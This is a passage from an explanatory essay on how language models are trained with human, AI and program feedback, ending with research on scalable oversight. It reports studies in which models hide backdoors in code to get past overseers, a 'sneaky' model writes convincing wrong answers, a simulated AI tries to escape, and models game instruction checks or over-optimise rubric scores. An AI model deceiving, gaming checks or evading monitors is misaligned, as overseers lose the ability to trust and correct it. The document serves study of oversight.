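The principles themselves add very little knowledge. An instruction to choose the answer that a careful pharmacist would give contains no pharmacology. If the judge model learned about ibuprofen and kidneys in pretraining, the developer can get as many correct verdicts as it is willing to pay to compute. If the model instead learned the common belief that ibuprofen is harmless, it will tend to favour the dangerous answer to the man with the bad back, and asking it again won't help. Written principles work best when the developer already knows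 what it wants and needs a judge to apply that standard consistently, a role Coyne calls an extension of the designers.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could stand in for specialists. They gave six models the same guidelines and compared the models' labels with those of experts on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Four general-purpose models matched the experts on 64% to 69% of items on average. Results varied widely even within law. All four models scored above 83% on a set of contracts, but none scored above 47% on another set of legal texts.

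Extra computing didn't help much. Telling the four models to reason step by step lowered each model's average score, and two models built for reasoning did only slightly better than the rest. Accuracy improved when three models read one another's labels and reasons and then labelled the items again. But one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first label, even when another model had the right one.

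All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Models of that period could already pass professional exams but had trouble applying a profession's labelling rules to real documents, and that gap may have persisted in later models.

AI feedback has a much stronger record on work that developers would otherwise give to crowdworkers. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworker labels cost about 8 cents each, compared with about a tenth of a cent for labels from GPT-5.2. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 crowdworker labels, even though the larger set cost roughly a tenth as much in total.

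The advantage depended on how the researchers asked the question. In an early pilot, they asked people for a single overall judgement, and the labellers agreed only slightly more often than chance. The researchers then split the task in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2's labels produced better classifiers than people's labels only when the model answered the same two questions. So people worked out how to define the task before the model labelled anything, and they also labelled the 1,200 comments that the researchers used to tune and test the classifiers.

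### Programs that check answers

When a program can check an answer, training doesn't need a judge. Mehta and colleagues credit the Tülu 3 project with introducing this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They credit DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with making it popular.

To train the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers gave a pretrained model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for giving a correct final answer in the required format. They didn't fine-tune it on worked solutions first. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

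As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. It does this by calculating the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the four correct answers more likely, although nobody has explained what was good about it. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

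In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has to find a correct answer by itself before the checking program can reward it. With groups of 16 attempts, a model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups, while one that is right once in 10,000 attempts does so in only 0.16%. RLVR can build on weak abilities, but it is a poor way to teach facts the model has never seen, such as the side effects of a new drug.

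R1-Zero also relied on more human work than its name suggests. People wrote the competition problems and worked out the answers, even if they did so years earlier for students. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable worked examples that human annotators had helped to tidy up, and later added reward models of human preferences for general requests.

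Some pharmacy tasks suit this method. A developer could give the model lists of medicines, ask it to name every dangerous combination, and have a program compare the answers with a database of known interactions. The expertise would come from the pharmacists who compiled the database, and the developer could reuse their work millions of times in training without paying again. But the program couldn't check whether the man with the bad back would understand the warning, or decide whether one tablet would be acceptable in his case.

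Developers can be tempted to train on what a program can check instead of what they want. Mehta and colleagues point to IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, which checks requirements such as word counts and forbidden characters. A model told to avoid commas and the letter "c" can write nonsense and still pass if it leaves them out. The researchers also cite evidence that models trained on a small set of such requirements don't learn to follow new ones.

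Adding variety helps, and it can start from a modest amount of human work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training method that begins with handwritten instructions, each with a single requirement. A larger model then combines these into harder instructions with two to six requirements. Short programs check the mechanical requirements, such as the number of paragraphs. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) reports that, for work whose results can't be strictly checked, researchers are generally turning to rubrics with a model as the judge. This again raises the question of where the judge and the rubric get their expertise.

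### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use the same number of examples from each, even though their prices differ greatly. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares them at the same cost instead. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and pairs of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either these examples or human preference data. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

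| | Human labels | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per helpfulness example | $1.30 | $0.0102 |
| Examples for $100 | 76 | About 9,800 |
| Examples for $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 |

The human price is an estimate based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The main findings were the same at any price between $1.00 and $1.60 per example. The synthetic price covers computing, nearly all of it for judging. The judge model voted 32 times on each pair to reduce random errors, and these votes accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. A developer who used fewer votes could pay far less.

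Another model then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers, and the researchers recorded how often it preferred the trained model's. Models trained on synthetic data scored high with budgets of $200 to $400, and more spending brought little further benefit. When the researchers raised the synthetic budget to $1,000, one model's helpfulness score even fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

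By contrast, the best human dataset barely improved the models' helpfulness at budgets of up to $1,000. It became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. One model summarized fairly well before any training, and a small amount of human data made it much worse.

| Human summarization examples | Cost | How often the judge preferred the model's summary |
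|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't provide the benefits of both. The researchers split $13,000 between them, with 95% to 99% going to human labels. For one model's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below the 59% for human data alone and the 72% for the best synthetic run. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even when 90% of a budget goes to human labels, it buys about 14 synthetic examples for every human one.

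The source of the human data also mattered a great deal. Training on one dataset, which used Reddit scores to infer people's preferences, made every model less helpful. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with Reddit votes. Training on another dataset, whose labellers compared assistants' answers under detailed guidelines, gave steadily better results as the budget grew.

This is good evidence against buying a few hundred generic labels for general assistance. It is little evidence about expert labels, because Banerjee and colleagues tested everyday helpfulness and summaries of Reddit posts, and used no labels from specialists. The scores also came from another model's preferences. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts on each task and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other, but these tasks did not involve judging specialist material such as medical advice.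 The synthetic conversations also copied the structure of the dataset used for the helpfulness test, which may have given them an advantage over human data from elsewhere.

The cost gap looks even wider for experts. $13,000 buys 468 labels from pharmacists, at $111 an hour and 15 minutes per label. The same money buys more than a million synthetic examples. But synthetic data stopped helping long before a million examples, probably because the same two models had written and judged all of it. For a developer who has reached that limit, another million examples may help less than 468 labels that correct mistakes the two models share. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the limit.

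### Tasks written by models

Helpfulness is a general goal, while professional work involves thousands of distinct tasks. Collecting 100,000 gradings for each occupation in the O*NET database would cost billions of dollars, as calculated earlier, so a developer would gain a lot if models could write the training material for professional work. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models to create 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations, an average of about 184 per occupation.

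In one example, an employee must choose a supplier of shipping cartons. A model starts with the intended result, a recommendation backed by a cost comparison, and works backwards to the facts the comparison needs, such as demand forecasts and price quotes. It then finds or writes files containing those facts. A second model attempts the task and reports anything that makes it impossible, such as a missing freight charge, and a third repairs the files without giving away the answer. Finally, a strong "teacher" model, GLM-5.3, carries out the finished task, and the developer fine-tunes smaller models on a record of everything the teacher did.

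The tasks needed checking. When models only planned which files to create, 33% of the tasks had files that contradicted one another, and in 25% the given facts didn't support the intended calculation. More careful planning and the repair process cut these figures to 5% and 3%. In a trial with 5,000 tasks, the two improvements together raised the trained model's score by 81 Elo points. However, a model found all these defects, so the percentages exclude any it couldn't recognise.

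The full dataset raised one model's score from 879 to 1565 Elo points on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, with another model judging the results. Most of the improvement came from the first 5,000 tasks, which added 447 points. On the chess scale, a gap that size means the new version would beat the old one 93% of the time. Going from 75,000 to 110,000 tasks added 13 points, enough to win about 52% of the time. Larger models kept improving for longer in some comparisons, but the gains from adding tasks were clearly shrinking.

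The choice of teacher made a much bigger difference than the last 35,000 tasks did. Zeng and colleagues had two teachers demonstrate the same 30,000 tasks and trained a copy of the same model on each teacher's demonstrations.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Score of the model it taught |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1646 | 1483 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 1427 | 1248 |

Each model ended up well below its teacher. Even the best model trained on the full dataset reached only 1612, slightly less than GLM-5.3, which also stayed ahead on the three other benchmarks. The method is therefore a cheap way to pass professional skills from a strong model to a smaller one. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so the method doesn't explain how the strongest models could acquire skills that no available teacher has.

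### Rubrics drawn from research papers

A model that writes training material can also take its expertise from documents. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used scientific papers to teach models to plan research. For each paper, a model described the problem the scientists faced, without revealing their solution. It also wrote a rubric for judging a plan, based on what the paper showed to be important. Another model selected the ten best criteria.

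The model in training then wrote plans, and an unchanged copy of it graded them using the rubric. The copy had no more subject knowledge than the model in training, but it could check each plan against the rubric's criteria. In early tests, plans tended to grow longer because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers penalized plans over 750 words.

Human experts took part only in the final test. Twenty-five people with experience in machine learning compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three people judging the plans for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They considered the new plans more thorough but less feasible, and slightly less clear about what to do. The comparisons took 225 hours, which would cost about $25,000 at Mercor's average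 rate, far less than having experts grade every plan during training.

The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan. That is reassuring about the criteria included, but it doesn't show how many important ones were left out. The experts judged only machine learning plans. For medical research, Goel and colleagues relied on a panel of three models, whose majority verdicts on machine learning had agreed only modestly with the experts'. Too much training also caused overoptimization. After about 120 steps, the scores given by the copy kept rising, but those given by a stronger model no longer kept pace.

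When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on model-written summaries of how scientists had solved each problem in the papers, the share of criteria it met fell from 12% to 3%. The smaller model copied the style of the summaries and began to ignore explicit requirements. Training against rubrics raised the share to almost 30%.

### The gap between people's rubrics and models' rubrics

A paper contains much of the expertise needed to judge a plan for the research it describes, but writing a rubric from the question alone is much harder. Mehta and colleagues defend the cost of expert-written rubrics by citing a finding that models judge answers about 27 percentage points more accurately with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which had models choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs.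 Each model judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by human annotators. The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | A human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

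The judges could apply a good rubric fairly well but had trouble writing one. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 rubrics instead of four.

One of the prompts asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required answers to include a request for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer with a made-up rate of 3% over one that requested the rate. A rubric for the man with the bad back could similarly check the dose of ibuprofen and the advice about food, but give no credit for asking about his kidneys.

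The 27-point gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Chat and programming made up 60% of the collection, so the gap doesn't measure specialist knowledge. The experiment tested only whether rubrics led judges to the right choice, not whether training with them produced better models.

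Other studies suggest that the gap depends heavily on what material a model is given. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with those that doctors wrote for HealthBench, and found that models captured the general aim of a question but missed detailed clinical criteria. When a model was shown rubrics for similar questions, the rubrics it wrote were closer to the doctors'. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model derived from reference answers were about as effective for training another model as doctors' rubrics. In both cases, the model could draw on existing expert work.

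*RUBAS* (2026) found that, on safety tasks for AI agents, rubrics written by three models gave broadly the same pattern of scores as one that people had revised. The revised rubric was generally stricter, probably because people had tightened vague or lenient criteria. The rubrics may have been similar because people were revising an existing one instead of writing their own.

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a rubric is itself a research task. They had a model search for relevant facts and common mistakes over several rounds, then turn what it found into criteria. They also had an 8-billion-parameter model write the rubrics for its own training. After three rounds, it did better on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning than a version trained with GPT-5's rubrics, though it hadn't improved entirely by itself, because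 a larger model had supplied its first demonstrations. Searching can turn up published facts, such as the warning about kidneys, but it helps much less with knowledge that experts haven't written down.

### The argument from history

Some researchers think the field is repeating an old mistake by trying to extract expertise from people. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, used several hundred rules. For the man with the bad back, a rule might be to advise against ibuprofen if a patient takes lisinopril and a diuretic. Specialists found it hard to state everything they knew, new rules could conflict with old ones, and someone had to revise the rules whenever medicine changed. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work, called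 knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of AI.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use ever more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' understanding of a subject. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

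Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, extended this argument to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, which a program checked. For everyday goals, they suggest rewards based on measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

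The comparison between expert labels and the rules in expert systems is weak, so this history doesn't count heavily against the labels. An expert system can only apply the rules it is given, whereas a general learning method works out its own patterns from labelled examples and can keep improving with more data and computing power.

In image recognition, one of Sutton's examples, networks trained on hand-labelled data overtook hand-designed methods for detecting edges and shapes. ImageNet contained about 14 million images that online workers had sorted into categories. In 2012, a network trained on 1.2 million of them made far fewer errors than its rivals in an annual competition. Hand labelling had grown to this scale, but handwritten rules never grew comparably.

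Image recognition relied on labels from online workers for years before a cheaper source of data matched them. In 2021, OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web. It matched the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network on ImageNet's own test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Cheaper data could eventually replace expert labels too, although ImageNet's workers mostly needed to recognise everyday things, and far more people can do that than can judge a drug interaction.

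The proposal to replace labels with experience has a different weakness, which is that it needs a way to check results. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can verify a formal proof. Many professions have no such check, or have only a slow and very expensive one. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers can't build accurate simulators for much of medicine, and that learning by trial and error there raises ethical problems.

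The advice to the man with the bad back does have a measurable result, because a blood test would show whether it had harmed his kidneys. But suppose a week of ibuprofen harms 1 in 200 patients like him, while the safer advice leads to harm in 1 in 500 (both rates are invented). A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and half the patients would receive the dangerous advice. Reinforcement learning depends on many thousands of such comparisons. A pharmacist can judge the answer in 15 minutes, because doctors and researchers have already learned from what happened to earlier patients.

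## What happens when the model knows more than the expert?

A pharmacist's 15-minute verdict is useful only while the pharmacist can tell a good answer from a bad one. Models now match or beat professionals on many tasks. But someone who can't do a task as well as the model may still be able to find mistakes in its work or choose the better of two attempts, and training can use either kind of label.

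### Doing, finding and choosing

Suppose the man with the bad back asks for a review of all nine of his medicines, and the model writes a better one than the pharmacist could. The pharmacist's review would then be a poor demonstration, because fine-tuning on it would make the model worse. But the pharmacist can still look up a dose that seems too high, and can compare two of the model's reviews and pick the one that warns about the man's kidneys.

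Put some invented numbers on this. The pharmacist's reviews score 60 out of 100, while the model's average 70 and vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The better of two model reviews then averages 75.6 and the worse one 64.4. If the pharmacist picks the better one 80% of the time, the chosen reviews average

0.8 × 75.6 + 0.2 × 64.4 = 73.4

The pharmacist's choices therefore point the model towards answers that the pharmacist couldn't have written. The choices stop helping only when they are no better than chance.

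The hope that people can supervise work they couldn't do themselves depends on work being easier to judge than to do. Jan Leike, who had worked on this problem at OpenAI, argues that it is in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His claim is plausible for most of the medicine review. The pharmacist has to think of every relevant interaction to write the review, but can check it by looking up one claim at a time.

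Omissions are harder to catch. If the review leaves out an interaction the pharmacist has never heard of, nothing on the page prompts the pharmacist to look it up. A second review that mentions the interaction would help, because the pharmacist could check it. If both reviews leave it out, the pharmacist will choose between them on other grounds, and that choice won't train the model to mention the interaction.

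### Professionals against models

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, to compare models with people directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without labels showing which was which. (They may sometimes have guessed, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

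Each comparison took more than an hour, and the researchers collected nine per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, that would cost at least $220,000 per model.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* and Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* give later scores, up to April 2026. The last column shows the average number of comparisons needed to find one that the professional clearly wins.

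| Model | Matched or beat the professional | Comparisons per professional win |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.6 |

OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the model OpenAI launched in November 2026 scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. This gain does not show how often the new model beats a professional.

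The 2026 scores call for some caution. According to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, stressed that GDPval covers selected tasks, not whole professions. He also said that the grader may be a person or a program, so these scores may not all rest on experts' verdicts. The tasks are also tidier than real work, because the prompt contains all the necessary context and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

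Still, professionals now seem to lose or tie most of these contests as authors. Their record as judges is harder to read. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If each comparison has one right answer, and experts make mistakes independently, the chance p that an expert is right must satisfy

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives a p of 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. The assumptions are generous, because experts may share a taste for a certain style, and agreement may fall as models produce pairs of answers that are both excellent. But if they are roughly right, an expert who usually loses to the model can still supply useful preference labels.

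The experts also gave reasons for their choices. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. The researchers then wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its documents carefully, including how they looked on the page. This removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and raised its win rate by 5 points.

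### Finding work that models still fail

Experts who write training tasks increasingly have to find something the model can't do. The GDPval scores suggest how much harder this has become. A professional who picked seven-hour tasks at random would have needed, on average, 13 hours of work to find one on which they clearly beat Claude Opus 4.1, and 46 hours to find one on which they clearly beat GPT-5.5. Someone who knows the model's weak spots will be quicker. But deadlines have become shorter, at least for the retail expert whose target time per task fell by more than half.

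Mathematicians are close to running out of ready-made problems. Mint reports that GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the company's new model. The second score is from the corrected version of the benchmark, so removing faulty problems may explain some of the rise, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0% on that same version.

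Medicine looks less settled. In the same OpenAI tables, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on HealthBench Professional, a separate test from the HealthBench that Gunjal and colleagues used for training. These scores show that the test can still distinguish between models, but the tables contain no score for doctors, so they don't show whether doctors would do better.

Models apparently fail many tasks in finance and law, provided the tasks are long and messy enough. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the important facts in about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the whole benchmark, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

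This doesn't contradict the GDPval scores. GDPval gives the model the facts it needs, while GDPx makes the model look for them. GDPval also credits a model for doing better than a person, whereas GDPx sets a pass mark that a person might miss too. Without human scores, a model's zero doesn't show that a junior banker would pass. The tasks also came from fourteen specialist data companies, which have a commercial interest in low scores. Even so, specialists can evidently still write assignments that the best models fail. A single exam question is no longer enough, though, and an assignment with 2,000 files costs far more to write and check.

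### Practising on a problem that experts can mark

Researchers want to test methods for supervising superhuman work before they need them, but the results are hard to mark. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get good answers with help from the model but not from experts, and the researchers then compare those answers with experts' answers.

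Their participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone or people without it. This was encouraging because the method was only conversation, but the study tested people's answers and did not train a model on them.

As Leike points out, sandwiching won't scale, because eventually no one available to hire will be able to mark the results. Testing whether an answer works avoids the need for a better expert, but only where a safe test exists.

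Leike proposes testing the judge with deliberate flaws instead. A researcher takes an answer of unknown quality and inserts a flaw, which almost certainly makes it worse. A judge who can't tell the two versions apart fails. For example, a pharmacist might not know whether a model's medicine review is the best possible, but can multiply one dose by ten and see whether the judge notices. The flaws have to resemble the mistakes models make, which Leike admits is difficult. One approach is to train a second model to insert flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible.

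### Models that help the judge

Another remedy is to give the judge an AI assistant. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described them, and the researchers trained the critic on these examples with RLHF. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. Leike estimates that matching the improvement through pretraining would have taken about 30 times as much computing power.

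That test used the same kind of inserted bugs as the training, so the critic had an advantage. The more important question was whether critiques helped people. The researchers asked people to judge whether programs were correct without running the code. Those with critiques did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Models have improved a lot since then, which could make critiques more helpful, but they also write code that is harder to check.

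A related experiment changed the answers that people judged. Using school mathematics problems, researchers trained an "honest" model to write correct solutions that would convince a small checking model, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would convince it. They trained the checker to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, people who had only 45 seconds to read a solution became better at judging whether it was right. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions.

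Training the honest model for clarity meant that it solved fewer problems than it could have otherwise. Leike suggests letting a model think privately first and then write a version for the checker, but his team hadn't tried this. The result of training for clarity suggests that an expert's ability to judge a model's work is not fixed. A pharmacist could remain useful for longer if a model lays out its medicine review drug by drug, with a source for each claim, than if it gives only a list of changes.

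### Debate and other contests

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in one model's argument, but the other model has an incentive to point it out. For the man with the bad back, one model would argue that he can take ibuprofen and the other that he can't. The second would bring up his kidneys, and the judge would only have to decide whether that objection was sound.

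Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how debate and three other contests change as the two sides become unequal. Language models played both the overseer and the opponent. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role, so that

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

They also rated each model's general ability, using scores from a public website where people compare chatbots, and estimated the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points stronger on that scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9%.

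| Contest | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge in a debate can succeed half the time by flipping a coin, while random play almost never wins the other contests, so debate's higher success rate doesn't by itself show that it works better.

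These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the overseer would have a 300-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's strength as either overseer or opponent. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, a single stage succeeds 36% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 64% of the time, or 41% together. With four equal stages, the overall chance falls to 33%. If the overseer has no initial advantage, adding stages lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one stage to 6% with two.

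How much each side gains from extra ability may matter more than the success rates. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning judges over. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more from extra ability than the overseer did. This bears on Leike's suggestion that a monitor could keep a model of similar size honest if detecting misconduct is easier than committing it. At the levels tested, hiding a flaw was harder than spotting one, and even the strongest opponents got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The opponent's larger gains are less reassuring, but they came from more of the hidden flaws working, and the flaws that worked were no harder to spot.

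Engels and colleagues used simple games, instructed the models to misbehave, and had no human overseers. A pharmacist with a reference book might do better or worse than a weak language model. The figures are best read as a warning that a method can help a judge who is slightly weaker than the model and still fail when the gap between them is large.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A strong model may be able to learn a task correctly from a teacher who often makes mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, using a small model in place of the human expert. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with the same large model trained on correct answers.

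The score is the performance gap recovered, here measured from the weak teacher's accuracy. The large model, or student, can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of the subject, and the correct labels fit what it has learned better than the mistakes do. REALM, the method for estimating annotators' reliability, probably preserved the outvoted expert's judgment for the same reason.

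On ordinary language tasks, students clearly outperformed their teachers, even when the students were pretrained with 10,000 times as much compute as the teachers. On preference labels, which matter most for RLHF, students barely outperformed them. Leike calls this some evidence that RLHF won't scale. If human judges become weak teachers in the same sense, a model trained on their preferences may be capable of much better work than it produces. He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that people are not small models and in 2024 could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

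By 2026, AI systems were working on this problem themselves. Anthropic introduced the project in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) as a way to help oversight keep pace with models. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. If those figures are right, the 2023 results were poor partly because researchers had not yet found better methods. But the automated researchers could tell which ideas worked because someone had the correct answers, which are needed to calculate the gap recovered. A developer whose model has surpassed every expert will not have those answers.

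### Twenty-eight researchers and an automated team

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), compared automated researchers with experienced people. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and devised training methods to reduce it. They tested the methods on small open models for up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

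Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the original score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

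The human side were 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a published paper on one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and produced 30 across seven of the ten behaviours. The automated team's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

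Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The scoring made that a severe handicap. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, and one trial run might have revealed which benchmark was the problem. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per behaviour, compared with about four human ideas. If both sides had drawn ideas at random from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. So the automated team would probably have won even if its typical idea had been no better than the typical human one.

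Being able to make 150 attempts is still an advantage, and a cheap one. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, plus the price of the chips, compared with $1,200 for a person's eight hours.

The study also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. Thirty runs began with an idea from one of the researchers, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This result is stronger evidence about expert labelling, because here the human ideas did get tested and improved. It suggests that another eight hours of an expert's thinking added little to what experts had already published. Human knowledge could still have been useful to both groups, since all the agents had read the same papers, mostly written by people.

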